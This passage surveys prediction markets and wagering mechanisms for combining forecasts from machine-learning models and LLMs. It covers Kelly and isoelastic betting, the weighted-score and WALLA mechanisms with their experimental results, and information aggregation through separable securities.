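Storkey and colleagues show that the pooling rule depends on the participants' attitudes to risk. In their machine learning markets, each participant maximizes the expected utility of its wealth. Logarithmic utility gives the linear pool, as in a Kelly market. The exponential utility −e^(−W) gives an unweighted logarithmic pool, because a participant's bets don't grow with its wealth, and so participants gain no influence from past accuracy.

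Isoelastic utilities lie between these two:

U(W) = (W^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η).

A higher η means more aversion to risk, and logarithmic utility is the limit at η = 1. On a yes-or-no question, an isoelastic bettor behaves like a Kelly bettor whose log odds are a weighted average of two values: the isoelastic bettor's own log odds, with weight 1/η, and those implied by the price, with weight 1 − 1/η. For the models that assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the price rises from 0.60 at η = 1 to about 0.62 at η = 2, and approaches the logarithmic pool's 0.64 as η grows. With three or more outcomes, a high η favours outcomes that several participants consider plausible over those that only one supports. Stakes remain proportional to wealth, so splitting a model's budget equally between two copies of it leaves the price unchanged.

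*An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) specifies the bets directly instead of deriving them from utilities. Its market is a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories. Each participant has a budget and a betting function, which determines the share of the budget to bet on each category, given the case and the prices. The market sets prices so that the total budget stays the same whichever category is correct. Training consists of settling bets on cases whose category is known.

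They examine four betting functions:

- With constant betting, a participant spends a fixed share of its budget, divided in proportion to its probabilities. The price is then a budget-weighted linear pool.
- With linear betting, it spends less on a category as the price rises.
- With aggressive betting, it stakes its full probability on a category up to the price it thinks is fair, and nothing once the price is slightly higher.
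- With logistic betting, each participant represents one input variable, and the price is the prediction of a logistic regression with the budgets as coefficients.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, is a constant-betting market in which every tree has the same budget. Barbu and Lay prove that training a constant-betting market with small bets maximizes the likelihood of the training data. With other betting functions, training does this approximately.

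### Experiments with artificial markets

Barbu and Lay's main experiments isolate the effect of the budgets. They grew 50 decision trees, made each leaf of each tree a participant that bets only on the cases that reach it, and compared markets of these leaves with a random forest of the same trees. On 31 standard datasets, averaged over 100 runs, constant and aggressive betting had significantly lower error than the forest on 22 datasets, and linear betting on 19. None of the three was significantly worse on any dataset. The gains were usually small. With constant betting, the median improvement was about 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was on a sonar dataset, where the error fell from 16.6% to 14.1%.

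The paper also reports tests on 5,000 artificial datasets for which the true probabilities could be calculated. Constant and aggressive betting estimated these probabilities better than the forest did on easier problems, where an ideal classifier would err no more than 28% of the time. Linear betting was better on the hardest ones. Constant betting significantly outperformed implicit online learning, another method for adjusting weights case by case, on nine datasets and was never worse.

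The comparison with boosting used 54 CT scans containing 569 lymph nodes. Boosting trains classifiers one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Barbu and Lay divided 32 classifiers trained by the AdaBoost algorithm into 2,048 participants, gave them AdaBoost's weights as starting budgets, and let them bet on the training cases. At three false alarms per scan, betting raised the share of lymph nodes detected from 79.6% to 81.2%. Performance declined after about 16 passes through the training data, so budgets can overfit like other weights.

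Lay and Barbu (2012) later extended the approach to numerical predictions in *The Artificial Regression Market*. One version of the market had significantly lower error than a random forest on 12 of 23 datasets and higher error on 3. A second version had lower error on 11 and higher error on 2. These results overstate the markets' accuracy because Lay and Barbu used the number of training passes that gave the lowest error on the test data.

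Storkey and colleagues tested markets of 20 decision trees with varied levels of risk aversion. These markets had better log scores on new cases than a random forest of the same trees on all seven datasets, and they also beat single decision trees and neural networks. The researchers compared the effects of utility choice and wealth reallocation over repeated training on one dataset, where the choice of utility improved the score more. The trees were all about equally good, so favouring some over others could help only a little. Storkey and colleagues report that reallocation helps more when some participants are much worse than the rest.

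Copies of one language model present the same difficulty. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, $100 each to trade on 50 questions through an LMSR market. Winnings and losses carried over between questions. The market answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and a single copy answered 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The copies tended to make the same mistakes, so wealth could not shift to a more accurate participant. The copies also used a simple staking rule instead of Kelly betting.

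Other recent work uses profit to decide which participants stay in the market. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes markets in which simple trading programs buy contracts when a case resembles their training examples. After each round of training, the market deletes the unprofitable programs and creates variations of the most profitable ones. An earlier market of this kind predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether repeat studies would confirm published findings in the social sciences. But that figure covered only about a third of the test cases. In the others, no program traded because the case was not similar enough to the training examples.

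In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained such programs on 402 replication studies and tested them on 30 further claims from six fields. They compared program-only markets with hybrid markets, in which researchers traded alongside the programs. For three of the fields, they also ran researcher-only markets.

| Field | Mean error, programs only | Mean error, hybrid | Mean error, humans only |
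|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | – |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | – |

The error is the distance between the final price and the outcome. The programs' average error was 0.47, barely better than the 0.5 from a constant price of 0.5 or the 0.48 from a constant price of 0.67. Their final prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted replication for all 30 claims, of which 17 replicated. They did worst in psychology, which supplied more than half of the training data. The test also did not show whether unequal budgets help, because every program had enough cash to last through each market.

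### Luck, concentration and changing abilities

Early luck can give a poor forecaster a large budget. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and two models with equal budgets bet on it by the Kelly rule. One always forecasts 70% and the other 90%. The event has a 34% chance of happening three times in a row, which would leave the overconfident model with 68% of their combined budget. If the event doesn't happen the fourth time, that share falls to 41%. The effect of early luck fades as results accumulate.

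A model can lose most or all of its budget on one unlucky bet. Suppose two models have equal budgets, and one assigns an event a probability of 99.9% while the other assigns 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the first model loses 99% of its budget. A model that assigned 100% would lose everything and could never recover. Overconfident language models are therefore likely to lose nearly all their budget, even if they answer most questions correctly.

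The usual remedy is fractional Kelly betting, in which a model stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, a compromise between the model's own estimate and the price. Settlement then multiplies its wealth by

1 − λ + λ × p(outcome)/price(outcome).

With λ = 0.2, a model can lose at most 20% of its budget on one question. If the three models in the first table all use this fraction and the event happens, the next price is 0.62 instead of 0.70. Deferring to the price is also often sensible. In one online sports forecasting contest, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of participants. A model can learn its own fraction by treating its belief and the price as two experts and shifting weight to whichever has the better record.

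Full Kelly betting has another problem when no model is right. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) considers an event with a true probability of 0.6 and two bettors, one who always estimates 0.3 and one who always estimates 0.8. With full Kelly betting, the more accurate bettor eventually holds all the money and the price settles at 0.8. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount in simulations, both survived and the average price was 0.6. Inaccurate participants can therefore improve the price if their errors offset those of others.

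*Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) finds that this result is fragile. Its mathematical analysis of two fractional Kelly bettors shows that the average price generally differs from the true probability and can be further from it than one bettor's belief. If both beliefs are too high or both are too low, the bettor whose belief is closer to the truth eventually holds nearly all the money, whatever fraction of the full Kelly stake each one bets. *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) proves that prices converge to the correct values when some participants use strategies that survive against any opponents. But Bottazzi and Giachini point out that the best strategy against all opponents requires knowing the true probability. The safest conclusion is that smaller stakes preserve diversity but don't guarantee an accurate price.

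Accumulated wealth also makes a market slow to adjust when a model changes. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.1 in log score on each of 100 questions. A is then about 22,000 times as rich. If an upgrade makes B the better model by the same margin, B needs another 100 questions to match A's wealth. Fractional Kelly betting can reduce the influence of old results. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price tracked the event's past frequency, with each result's weight falling by 4% per round. The price also remained volatile when the true probability was constant. Storkey and colleagues left tests with changing data to future work.

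An operator can set a minimum budget more directly by taking 1% of every budget after each question and dividing the total equally among the models. In the example, B would still have about 5% of the wealth when it improved and would catch up about 25 questions later.

### Specialists and separate budgets

A model with a single budget has the same influence on every subject, even if its accuracy varies. Suppose a specialist assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% in its own field and 50% elsewhere, while a generalist with the same starting wealth assigns it 70% everywhere. If one question in ten belongs to the specialist's field, the specialist's share of the wealth falls from half to 6% after ten questions. On the next question in its field, the price of the correct answer is only 0.71, compared with 0.80 for a plain average.

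If the specialist did not bet outside its field, it would avoid these losses and hold 56% of the wealth after the same ten questions. Barbu and Lay's tree leaves work this way. In one demonstration, six participants that each bet on only part of a plane together classified 2,000 points without an error, although three of them were poor classifiers on their own. But a language model, unlike a tree leaf, has no fixed domain, so it has to recognize when a question is outside its competence.

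Separate budgets for each subject don't depend on that self-knowledge. A model that loses its budget for law still has its full budget for software, and the market can now beat the best single model, because its benchmark is the best model in each subject. The drawback is slower learning. The limit on excess log loss applies to each subject separately, so with three models and 20 subjects the total rises from 1.10 to 22. Each budget also depends on fewer results, so luck matters more. The operator must choose subjects broad enough to supply a useful record and narrow enough that a model's ability is similar throughout, unless the models can learn to set a different stake for each question, as in the mechanism Luo and colleagues propose.

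## Wagering mechanisms: one report and one stake per question

In a wagering mechanism, each model submits one probability and chooses a new stake for every question, without seeing what the others submit. Once the outcome is known, the mechanism scores the probabilities and moves money from models with low scores to models with high ones. There is no price and no order of trading. The operator sees each model's probability, which can't be read from a market price, and can combine the probabilities in any way, for example by averaging them with the stakes as weights.

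Racetracks have long used a simple version, the parimutuel system, in which everyone who backed the winner splits the whole pool in proportion to their stakes. It is a poor way to learn what bettors believe, because the best bet depends on how much other people have put on each horse, and a bettor who gives a horse a 60% chance may place the same bet as one who gives it 90%.

### The weighted-score mechanism

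Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, combined the shared pool with a proper scoring rule. Let w_i be participant i's stake, W the sum of all stakes, and s_i the score of its forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its net payoff is

w_i × (s_i − Σ w_j s_j / W).

The sum is the average score of all participants, weighted by stake. A participant gains if it scores above this average and loses if it scores below. It cannot lose more than its stake.

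Suppose the three models from the opening case stake 40, 40 and 80, and the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty.

| Forecast | Stake | Score if there is a flaw | Net payoff | Score if there is none | Net payoff | Expected payoff by the model's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 0.64 | −8.1 | 0.84 | +13.9 | +5.1 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.75 | −3.7 | 0.75 | +10.3 | +3.3 |
| 90% | 80 | 0.99 | +11.8 | 0.19 | −24.2 | +8.2 |

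If there is a flaw, the weighted average score is 0.8425, so the 90% model gains 80 × (0.99 − 0.8425) = 11.8. One can also read the payoffs as bets between pairs of models, as *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) does for the Brier version. The 40% model pays 7.0 to the 90% model and 1.1 to the 50% model, and the 50% model pays 4.8 to the 90% model. Each transfer is proportional to both stakes and to the difference between the two scores.

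To see why honesty pays, rewrite the payoff as

w_i × (1 − w_i/W) × (s_i − average score of the others).

Once the stakes are fixed, a participant's report affects only its own score, s_i. Because the scoring rule is proper, reporting its true belief gives the participant the highest expected score and therefore the highest expected payoff. If the model that believes 90% reports 99%, its expected payoff falls from 8.2 to 7.9. The loss grows with the square of the misreport, so small exaggerations lower the expected payoff very little.

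### Desired properties

The literature judges wagering mechanisms by a common list of properties:

- Incentive compatibility: a participant maximizes its expected payoff by reporting its true belief.
- Individual rationality: by its own belief, a participant that reports honestly never expects to lose.
- Budget balance: the net payoffs sum to zero. Under weak budget balance, the operator may make a profit but never a loss.
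- Normality: if another participant's forecast improves, as judged by my belief, my expected payoff falls.
- Sybilproofness: nobody gains by dividing a stake among several identities.
- No arbitrage: no report guarantees a gain whatever the outcome.

The weighted-score mechanism has all of these properties except the last. In the table, the payoffs always sum to zero (budget balance), yet each model's expected payoff is positive under its own belief (individual rationality). Sybilproofness corresponds to budget additivity in the LMSR. Ten copies of the 90% model staking 8 each would receive the same total payoff as one copy staking 80.

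Lambert and colleagues also proved in 2008 that, among mechanisms with smooth payoffs that treat all participants alike, only the weighted-score family is incentive compatible, budget balanced, normal and sybilproof. Mechanisms in this family can differ only in their scoring rule, which may vary with the total amount staked. A mechanism without arbitrage must therefore give up at least one of these properties.

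### Removing arbitrage

Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that whenever participants in a weighted-score mechanism disagree, another participant can make a guaranteed profit. Suppose a fourth participant joins the three models and has no information about software, but can guess their reports and stakes. It stakes 40 and reports 67.5%, the stake-weighted average of their forecasts. Its Brier penalty is then 0.052 lower than their average penalty whether or not there is a flaw, so it makes a certain profit of 1.66. This gap is the stake-weighted variance of the three forecasts. Any report between about 60% and 71% also guarantees a profit.

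Their solution is to change the benchmark. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) summarizes the mechanism as comparing each participant with the aggregate of all the other reports. In the simplest case, the benchmark becomes the score of the others' average forecast instead of the average of their scores. The fourth participant now earns nothing by copying the average, because its score equals its benchmark. Honesty remains optimal, since a participant can't influence its benchmark. In the three-model example, the operator now keeps 2.8 whatever the outcome, so the mechanism is only weakly budget balanced.

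It also loses normality. Luo and colleagues give an example in which I believe the probability is 50%, while two rivals report 100% and 0%, and the second has staked twice as much as the first. Their stake-weighted average is 33%. If the first rival moves to 50%, its forecast improves in my view, but the average drops to 17% and becomes easier for me to beat because the rivals' errors no longer partly cancel out.

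Rewarding honest reports also limits how much of the stakes a mechanism can put at risk. In the example, the 90% model staked 80 but could lose only 24.2, even though both it and the 40% model stood to gain from a larger bet by their own forecasts. *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2017) found that the existing incentive-compatible mechanisms all left much of the participants' budgets unused. Such an outcome is not Pareto optimal. According to *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018), no deterministic mechanism can combine Pareto optimality with incentive compatibility, individual rationality and budget balance.

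Random payments loosen this constraint. In a variant by Lambert and colleagues, the operator flips a coin after the reports are in. The operator uses the Brier score on heads and the zero-one score, which only checks whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, on tails. The Brier half keeps honest reporting strictly optimal, and the zero-one half raises the amounts at risk. If there was a flaw, the model that forecast 40% would lose 30 of its stake of 40 on tails, instead of 8.1.

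### Two problems for models that learn

In the weighted-score mechanism, the best stake is all or nothing. If a model expects to score higher than the others' average, its expected payoff rises with its stake. The 50% model in the example expects to gain 3.3 with a stake of 40 and 6.6 with a stake of 120. If a model expects to score lower, its best stake is zero. The stake then shows only whether a model considers itself better than the rest, and an operator who uses stakes as weights gets a plain average of the reports from models that do. A model that is learning how much to stake also gets little guidance, because the best stake is always at one extreme or the other.

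The other problem is that the proof of honesty assumes immutable beliefs, which don't change in response to what other participants do. A participant that reasons about the others can do slightly better by reporting a probability slightly different from the one it believes. The 2014 paper gives an example with three players. The first knows nothing and stakes 1. The second always knows the outcome and stakes 10. The third sometimes discovers that the event will not happen and then stakes 10; otherwise it stays out. The first player's honest forecast is 50%, but its best report is 42/85, or about 49.4%.

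The cause is the factor 1 − w_i/W in the payoff. It is 20/21 when the third player takes part and 10/11 when it doesn't, so the first player has slightly more at stake when the third player has bet. That happens only when the event is not going to occur, so the first player shifts its report slightly towards "no". Lambert and colleagues show that every non-trivial budget-balanced wagering mechanism can produce such a bias, and that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants. It is probably too small to matter in most cases, so the all-or-nothing stake is the more serious problem.

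### WALLA

Luo and colleagues designed a mechanism that removes both problems. They call it WALLA, short for advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation. Participant i's net payoff is

w_i × (s_i − b_−i − c w_i).

The baseline b_−i is a benchmark score that depends only on the other participants' reports and stakes. The operator chooses the positive constant c, which sets the size of a tax that grows with the square of the stake.

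Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for any positive stake, even an unwise one. Participant i's report affects only its score s_i, which the payoff multiplies by the stake w_i and by no factor that depends on the others' stakes. The report that maximizes the expected score therefore also maximizes the expected payoff, and under a strictly proper rule only the true belief does this. A participant that learns something from the others' behaviour should report its updated belief.

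Now let A be the advantage that the participant expects, meaning its expected score minus the expected baseline. Its expected payoff is wA − cw², which is highest at

w = A / (2c)

if A is positive, and at zero otherwise. A participant that expects to be twice as far ahead stakes twice as much, and one that expects to be behind drops out. At the best stake the expected payoff is A²/(4c), so participation never has a negative expected value. Luo and colleagues used c = 1/2, which makes the best stake equal to A.

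The theorem concerns the advantage a model believes it has, which can differ greatly from its real advantage. Suppose each of the three models from the opening case takes its own forecast as correct and expects the other two to stake equal amounts. The 90% model expects to score 0.91 and the other two to average 0.705, so it stakes the difference, 0.205. The 40% model stakes 0.13, and the 50% model stakes 0.085. The model that disagrees most with the others stakes the most, whether or not it is right. For stakes to reflect real ability, models have to learn from experience how often they beat the others.

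WALLA has two versions. The baseline in WALLA I is the stake-weighted average of the other participants' scores. This preserves normality but allows arbitrage, as in the weighted-score mechanism, although only small stakes guarantee a profit because of the tax. The baseline in WALLA II is the score of the others' stake-weighted average forecast. This rules out arbitrage but loses normality, as in Chen and colleagues' mechanism.

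Neither version is budget-balanced, because the baseline leaves out the participant's own score and the payoffs no longer cancel. With scores between 0 and 1, the uncancelled part is at most Σw²/W, and the tax recovers cΣw². The operator's loss is therefore at most m − cm², where m is the largest stake, and this can't exceed 1/(4c). With c = 1/2, the limit is 0.5 per question, however many models take part. A higher c lowers the limit but also shrinks every stake. If all models respond optimally, their relative stakes and the combined forecast stay the same. A participant can now lose slightly more than its stake, because it also pays the tax.

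### How the models learned to stake

The experiments used four small open models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two medical models, Llama3-Aloe-8B and BioMistral 7B. Luo and colleagues left the models unchanged and took each forecast from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. To set the stakes, they attached a small neural network to each model. It takes as input the model's last hidden state, which is the internal numbers the model has computed by the end of the question, and outputs a stake between 0 and 1.

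After each question, a model can use its own payoff and stake to calculate what the best stake would have been. The network trains to predict this number. It never needs another model's forecast, stake or hidden state, so competing companies could each train their own networks. Training requires many questions with known answers. The main datasets ranged from about 38,000 to 183,000 questions, with 80% of each used for training.

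This training method makes models stake too much. The hindsight stake is never negative, so bad results count as zero when the network averages over similar questions. Suppose a model is equally likely to beat the baseline by 0.4 or to fall short by 0.4. Its best stake is zero, but the network learns to stake 0.2. Luo and colleagues mention that their training objective is slow to push stakes down to zero, which encourages models to keep participating. Their payoffs on MMLU, a 57-subject test, are consistent with overstaking. All four models had negative average payoffs and would have done better on average by staking nothing, though for two of them the result was within the margin of error.

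### Accuracy

In the most favourable test, Luo and colleagues ran four copies of Aloe on yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, and gave one randomly chosen copy per question private information in the form of the relevant research abstract. A copy answered 87.6% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it, so a good mechanism had to identify the copy that had read it. In another test, the four different models answered PubMedQA questions under the same conditions. They also answered questions from MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science), all without private information.

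The table compares WALLA I with three alternatives. Uniform averaging gives every model the same weight. Confidence weighting gives more weight to a model whose answer probabilities are further from even. Central weighting trains a single network on the hidden states of all the models. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE, both in percentage points.

| Method | PubMedQA, four copies | PubMedQA, four models | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
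|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 71.7 / 2.3 | 76.5 / 11.5 | 76.5 / 8.1 | 85.2 / 5.1 | 87.4 / 7.4 |
| Confidence weights | 79.2 / 2.7 | 77.3 / 3.1 | 74.4 / 4.6 | 86.6 / 1.4 | 89.2 / 2.7 |
| Central weights | 87.8 / 7.5 | 84.8 / 7.6 | 82.7 / 2.2 | 87.1 / 2.0 | 90.4 / 2.2 |
| WALLA I | 87.0 / 9.8 | 82.1 / 11.6 | 81.2 / 7.6 | 86.8 / 3.3 | 89.9 / 6.2 |
| WALLA I, logarithmic pool | – | 81.6 / 7.5 | 80.3 / 2.1 | 87.4 / 2.9 | 90.7 / 3.0 |
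| WALLA I, each model calibrated first | – | 86.2 / 11.1 | 82.5 / 10.6 | 87.7 / 8.2 | 89.6 / 8.6 |

With four copies, WALLA I raised accuracy from 71.7% under uniform averaging to 87.0%, almost as high as the copy with the abstract achieved alone. With eight copies, uniform averaging fell to 67.2%, while WALLA I was nearly unchanged at 87.1%. WALLA II gave similar results throughout.

The gains were smaller when the models differed only in ability. WALLA I beat uniform averaging by 4.7 points on MedMCQA, 1.6 on MMLU and 2.5 on ARC-Challenge. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge it did no better than Gemma 2 alone, which scored 87.2% and 90.4%. The ARC-Challenge result is still encouraging because the stake networks had trained on a different test, MMLU. Central weighting was more accurate than WALLA I in every column, by 0.3 to 2.7 points, but it requires every provider to hand over its model's hidden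 states.

Confidence weighting works badly when a model's confidence is misleading. On MedMCQA it was less accurate than a plain average, because weak models were confident too. In a harder version of PubMedQA, one of the four models received the relevant abstract and another an irrelevant one. The accuracy of confidence weighting fell from 77.3% to 71.4%, while that of WALLA I fell from 82.1% to 81.2%.

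Luo and colleagues also built a synthetic forecasting test, BayesX, in which good information often makes a forecaster less certain. Each event starts with a probability of 10% or 90%, and evidence can move the correct probability closer to 50%. One of four copies of Gemma 2 saw the evidence. The combined forecast differed from the correct probability by an average of 44 percentage points with confidence weighting, 33 with uniform averaging, 8.7 with WALLA I and 6.5 with central weighting.

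WALLA did worse with more copies. With twelve, its average error was 24 points, compared with 7.9 for central weighting. The informed copy still had the highest stake on every question. The error was probably large because the eleven uninformed copies each staked a little, as the training method encourages, and their stakes added up.

### Calibration

Staking did not reliably improve calibration. With four copies on PubMedQA, the ECE was 9.8 for WALLA I and 2.3 for the uniform average. With four different models on PubMedQA, the two were about equal, and on the other three datasets WALLA I was better by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Confidence weighting had a lower ECE than WALLA I in every case.

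The uniform average answered only 71.7% of the questions correctly, and its average confidence was about the same. Its low ECE of 2.3 therefore partly reflects doubt that better use of the abstract would have removed. Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the questions that not every copy answered correctly, about 40% of the total. On these, the ECE was 30.9 for the uniform average and 3.1 for WALLA I.

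This reversal exaggerates WALLA's advantage, because removing questions that everyone got right makes any method look more overconfident. WALLA I's ECE fell from 9.8 to 3.1 when the easy questions were removed. It would have risen if WALLA I had been overconfident on the full set, so the combined forecasts must have been too cautious. Linear pools are typically too cautious, and here the copies without the abstract were still pulling the average towards 50%.

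Logarithmic pooling produces sharper forecasts, and it lowered WALLA I's ECE in all four columns where Luo and colleagues tested it. The largest improvement was on MedMCQA, where ECE fell from 7.6 to 2.1 and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. They did not report a logarithmic pool with equal weights, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement depends on the stakes.

Calibrating the models individually raised accuracy in three of the four columns, by as much as 4.1 points, because a calibrated model can better estimate when it has an advantage. But it worsened the calibration of the combined forecast, raising ECE from 7.6 to 10.6 on MedMCQA and from 3.3 to 8.2 on MMLU. This agrees with the theorem that averaging differing calibrated forecasts gives an uncalibrated result. An operator who wants calibrated forecasts from WALLA should therefore calibrate the combined forecast as well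 as the individual models.

The payoffs reward an individual model for becoming better calibrated. When Luo and colleagues calibrated only Gemma 2, which was badly overconfident on MedMCQA, its average loss there fell by half. Its loss on MMLU also fell, but by less than the margin of error.

### What the honesty theorem covers

These tests included no attempts to manipulate the mechanism. The forecasts came directly from unchanged models, and only the stake networks learned from payoffs. Luo and colleagues' claim that WALLA resists manipulation therefore rests on the theorem. This resistance is still an advantage over confidence weighting, which lets a model gain influence by overstating its confidence without penalty.

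The theorem covers a single participant that cares only about its expected payoff on the current question. It does not cover coalitions or participants that want to influence the combined forecast. Staking more than the optimum by an amount d reduces the expected payoff by only cd². Suppose the optimal stake for each of four models is 0.1. If one stakes 0.5 instead, its weight in the combined forecast rises from 25% to 62.5%, and its expected payoff falls by 0.08.

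## Private information: whether prices reveal what each trader knows

In a one-shot wagering mechanism, participants report before they learn what others think. Traders in a market see the price from earlier trades and can infer what those traders knew. They can then reach a conclusion that no average of separate reports would give.

Suppose a software release is secure only if three components are all sound. Each component has a 50% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and each of three models has inspected a different one. A contract that pays 1 if the release is secure opens at 1/8, or 0.125. All three components are in fact sound, and each model trades once, moving the price to its own belief:

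- The first model knows that its component is sound. The other two are both sound with probability 1/4, so it moves the price to 0.25.
- The second model reasons that the price would have dropped to 0 if the first model had found a flaw. Two components are therefore sound, and it moves the price to 0.5.
- The third model draws the same conclusion about both earlier trades. Its own component is sound too, so it moves the price to 1.

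Each trade doubles the price, so in an LMSR market with b = 100, each model earns 100 ln 2 = 69.3.

If the models had reported separately, each would have given a probability of 25%, so the median and both pools would also have been 25%. Extremizing away from the prior of 1/8, as if the three findings were independent given the answer, gives only 64%.

Each trader has to reason through more steps than the one before. The second model has to know how the first would have traded if its finding had been different. The third also has to know how the second interpreted the first trade.

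### When the price does not move

Suppose a release works only if its client and its server use the same version of a protocol. There are two versions, and each program is equally likely to use either. One model has read the client's code and another has read the server's code. Together they know whether the release works. But each model, whichever version it found, thinks there is a 50% chance that the other program matches. A contract on whether the release works opens at 0.5 and stays there, because neither model has a reason to trade and neither learns anything from the other's inaction.

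*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes an election market with the same structure. A local voter knows who will win the Iowa caucus, and an analyst in Washington knows only whether the caucus winner will also win the presidency. Both value a contract on the presidency at 0.50. If the market adds a contract on Iowa, the voter trades in it, and the analyst learns the caucus result from its price and then moves the presidential price to 0 or 1. In the software example, a contract on the client's version would solve the problem in the same way, even if the operator has no interest in that version.

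### Separable securities

In the two software examples, the first contract is separable and the second is not. A contract is non-separable if the traders can all agree on a wrong price. More exactly, for some prior and some price v, every trader expects the contract to be worth v whatever signal it has received, although the contract is worth something else in at least one possible state. All other contracts are separable.

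In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proves that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract converges to its expected value given all the traders' combined information. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only its own. For any non-separable contract, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

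The proof is by contradiction. If the price of a separable contract settled at a wrong value, some trader would have a chance of holding information that made trading at that price profitable. This opportunity would recur round after round, so leaving the price alone could not be optimal for that trader.

A contract is separable if and only if it passes the following test at every price v. It must be possible to assign a number, or "vote", to every signal a trader might receive so that the votes add up to a positive number in every state where the contract is worth more than v, and to a negative number in every state where it is worth less. For the contract on three sound components, a vote of +1 for "sound" and −3 for "flawed" works at any price between 0 and 1, because the votes sum to 3 if all components are sound and to at most −1 otherwise.

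No set of votes gives a positive total when the versions match and a negative total when they don't. Let a and a′ be the client model's votes for the old and new version, and s and s′ the server model's. The two matching cases require a + s and a′ + s′ to be positive, and the two mismatches require a + s′ and a′ + s to be negative. But the sums in each pair add up to a + a′ + s + s′, which cannot be both positive and negative.

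Many natural contracts are separable. Ostrovsky lists contracts that pay in exactly one state of the world, as in the three-component example. He also lists contracts whose value rises steadily with a weighted sum of the traders' signals, such as one that pays if at least two of the three components are sound. Problems arise when one trader's evidence can point in opposite directions depending on what another trader knows.

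Even then, the market fails only if the server is equally likely to be using either version. If the server had a 60% chance of using the new version, the client model would value the contract at 0.6 or 0.4, depending on what it had read. Its trade would reveal the client's version, and the server model would then know the answer. With a 51% chance, perfectly rational traders could still share information this way, but a language model whose estimates vary by a few percentage points between runs could not.

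Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan prove that an operator who wants a guarantee for every possible distribution of knowledge can need almost half as many contracts as there are possible states, even for a single event. With ten yes-or-no propositions and an event that covers half of the 1,024 combinations, the operator needs at least 511 contracts. If the operator knows which model has seen what, one contract can be enough, though it may be one that few people would think of trading. In the software example, it could pay 1 if the client uses the new version plus 2 if the server does, so its final value of 0, 1, 2 or 3 identifies both versions.

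Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders share a prior, care only about expected profit, reason perfectly and have unlimited opportunities to trade. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail to aggregate information if some traders are unsure of the probabilities and dislike that uncertainty. The opening price can then affect how much information the market reveals, and their experiment with prediction markets confirmed both results. According to *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), when traders can buy more information, some contracts reveal everything if that information is cheap enough, while others can fail however cheap it is.

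### When it pays to delay or bluff

The theorem guarantees only where the price ends up. Traders may mislead each other before then, and a real market may close long before the price gets there. How quickly traders reveal their information depends on whether their evidence overlaps or is more informative in combination.

In an example market with b = 100, model A trades, then model B, then A again. In one case, each model has run a test for a flaw that has a 50% prior probability. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. In the other case, a release is secure only if two components are both sound, and each model has inspected one of them. The table shows A's expected profit if B trades honestly.

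| Evidence | A trades honestly at once | A waits until B has traded |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests for the same flaw | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| Inspections of two components | 21.6 | 34.7 |

Trader A should trade before trader B when a second test adds less than the first. When a second inspection is worth more than the first because it settles the question, A should wait, and B will want to wait too if it also has several chances to trade.

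*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) combines results on these cases from two earlier papers, both of which Ostrovsky summarizes. The 2007 paper studied the LMSR with a limited number of trades. If the signals are independent given the outcome, like the two tests, it is an equilibrium for every trader to report its true belief at every opportunity. The 2008 paper, by Dimitrov and Sami, studied signals that are independent before the outcome is known, like the inspections, in a market with unlimited rounds. Honest trading at every step is then generally not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium guarantees that the traders will resolve all uncertainty within a finite number of rounds.

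To discourage waiting, Dimitrov and Sami proposed discounting later profits. They proved that, with two traders who each have one signal, prices then reveal the traders' information in the limit, under an additional condition on how strongly the signals complement each other.

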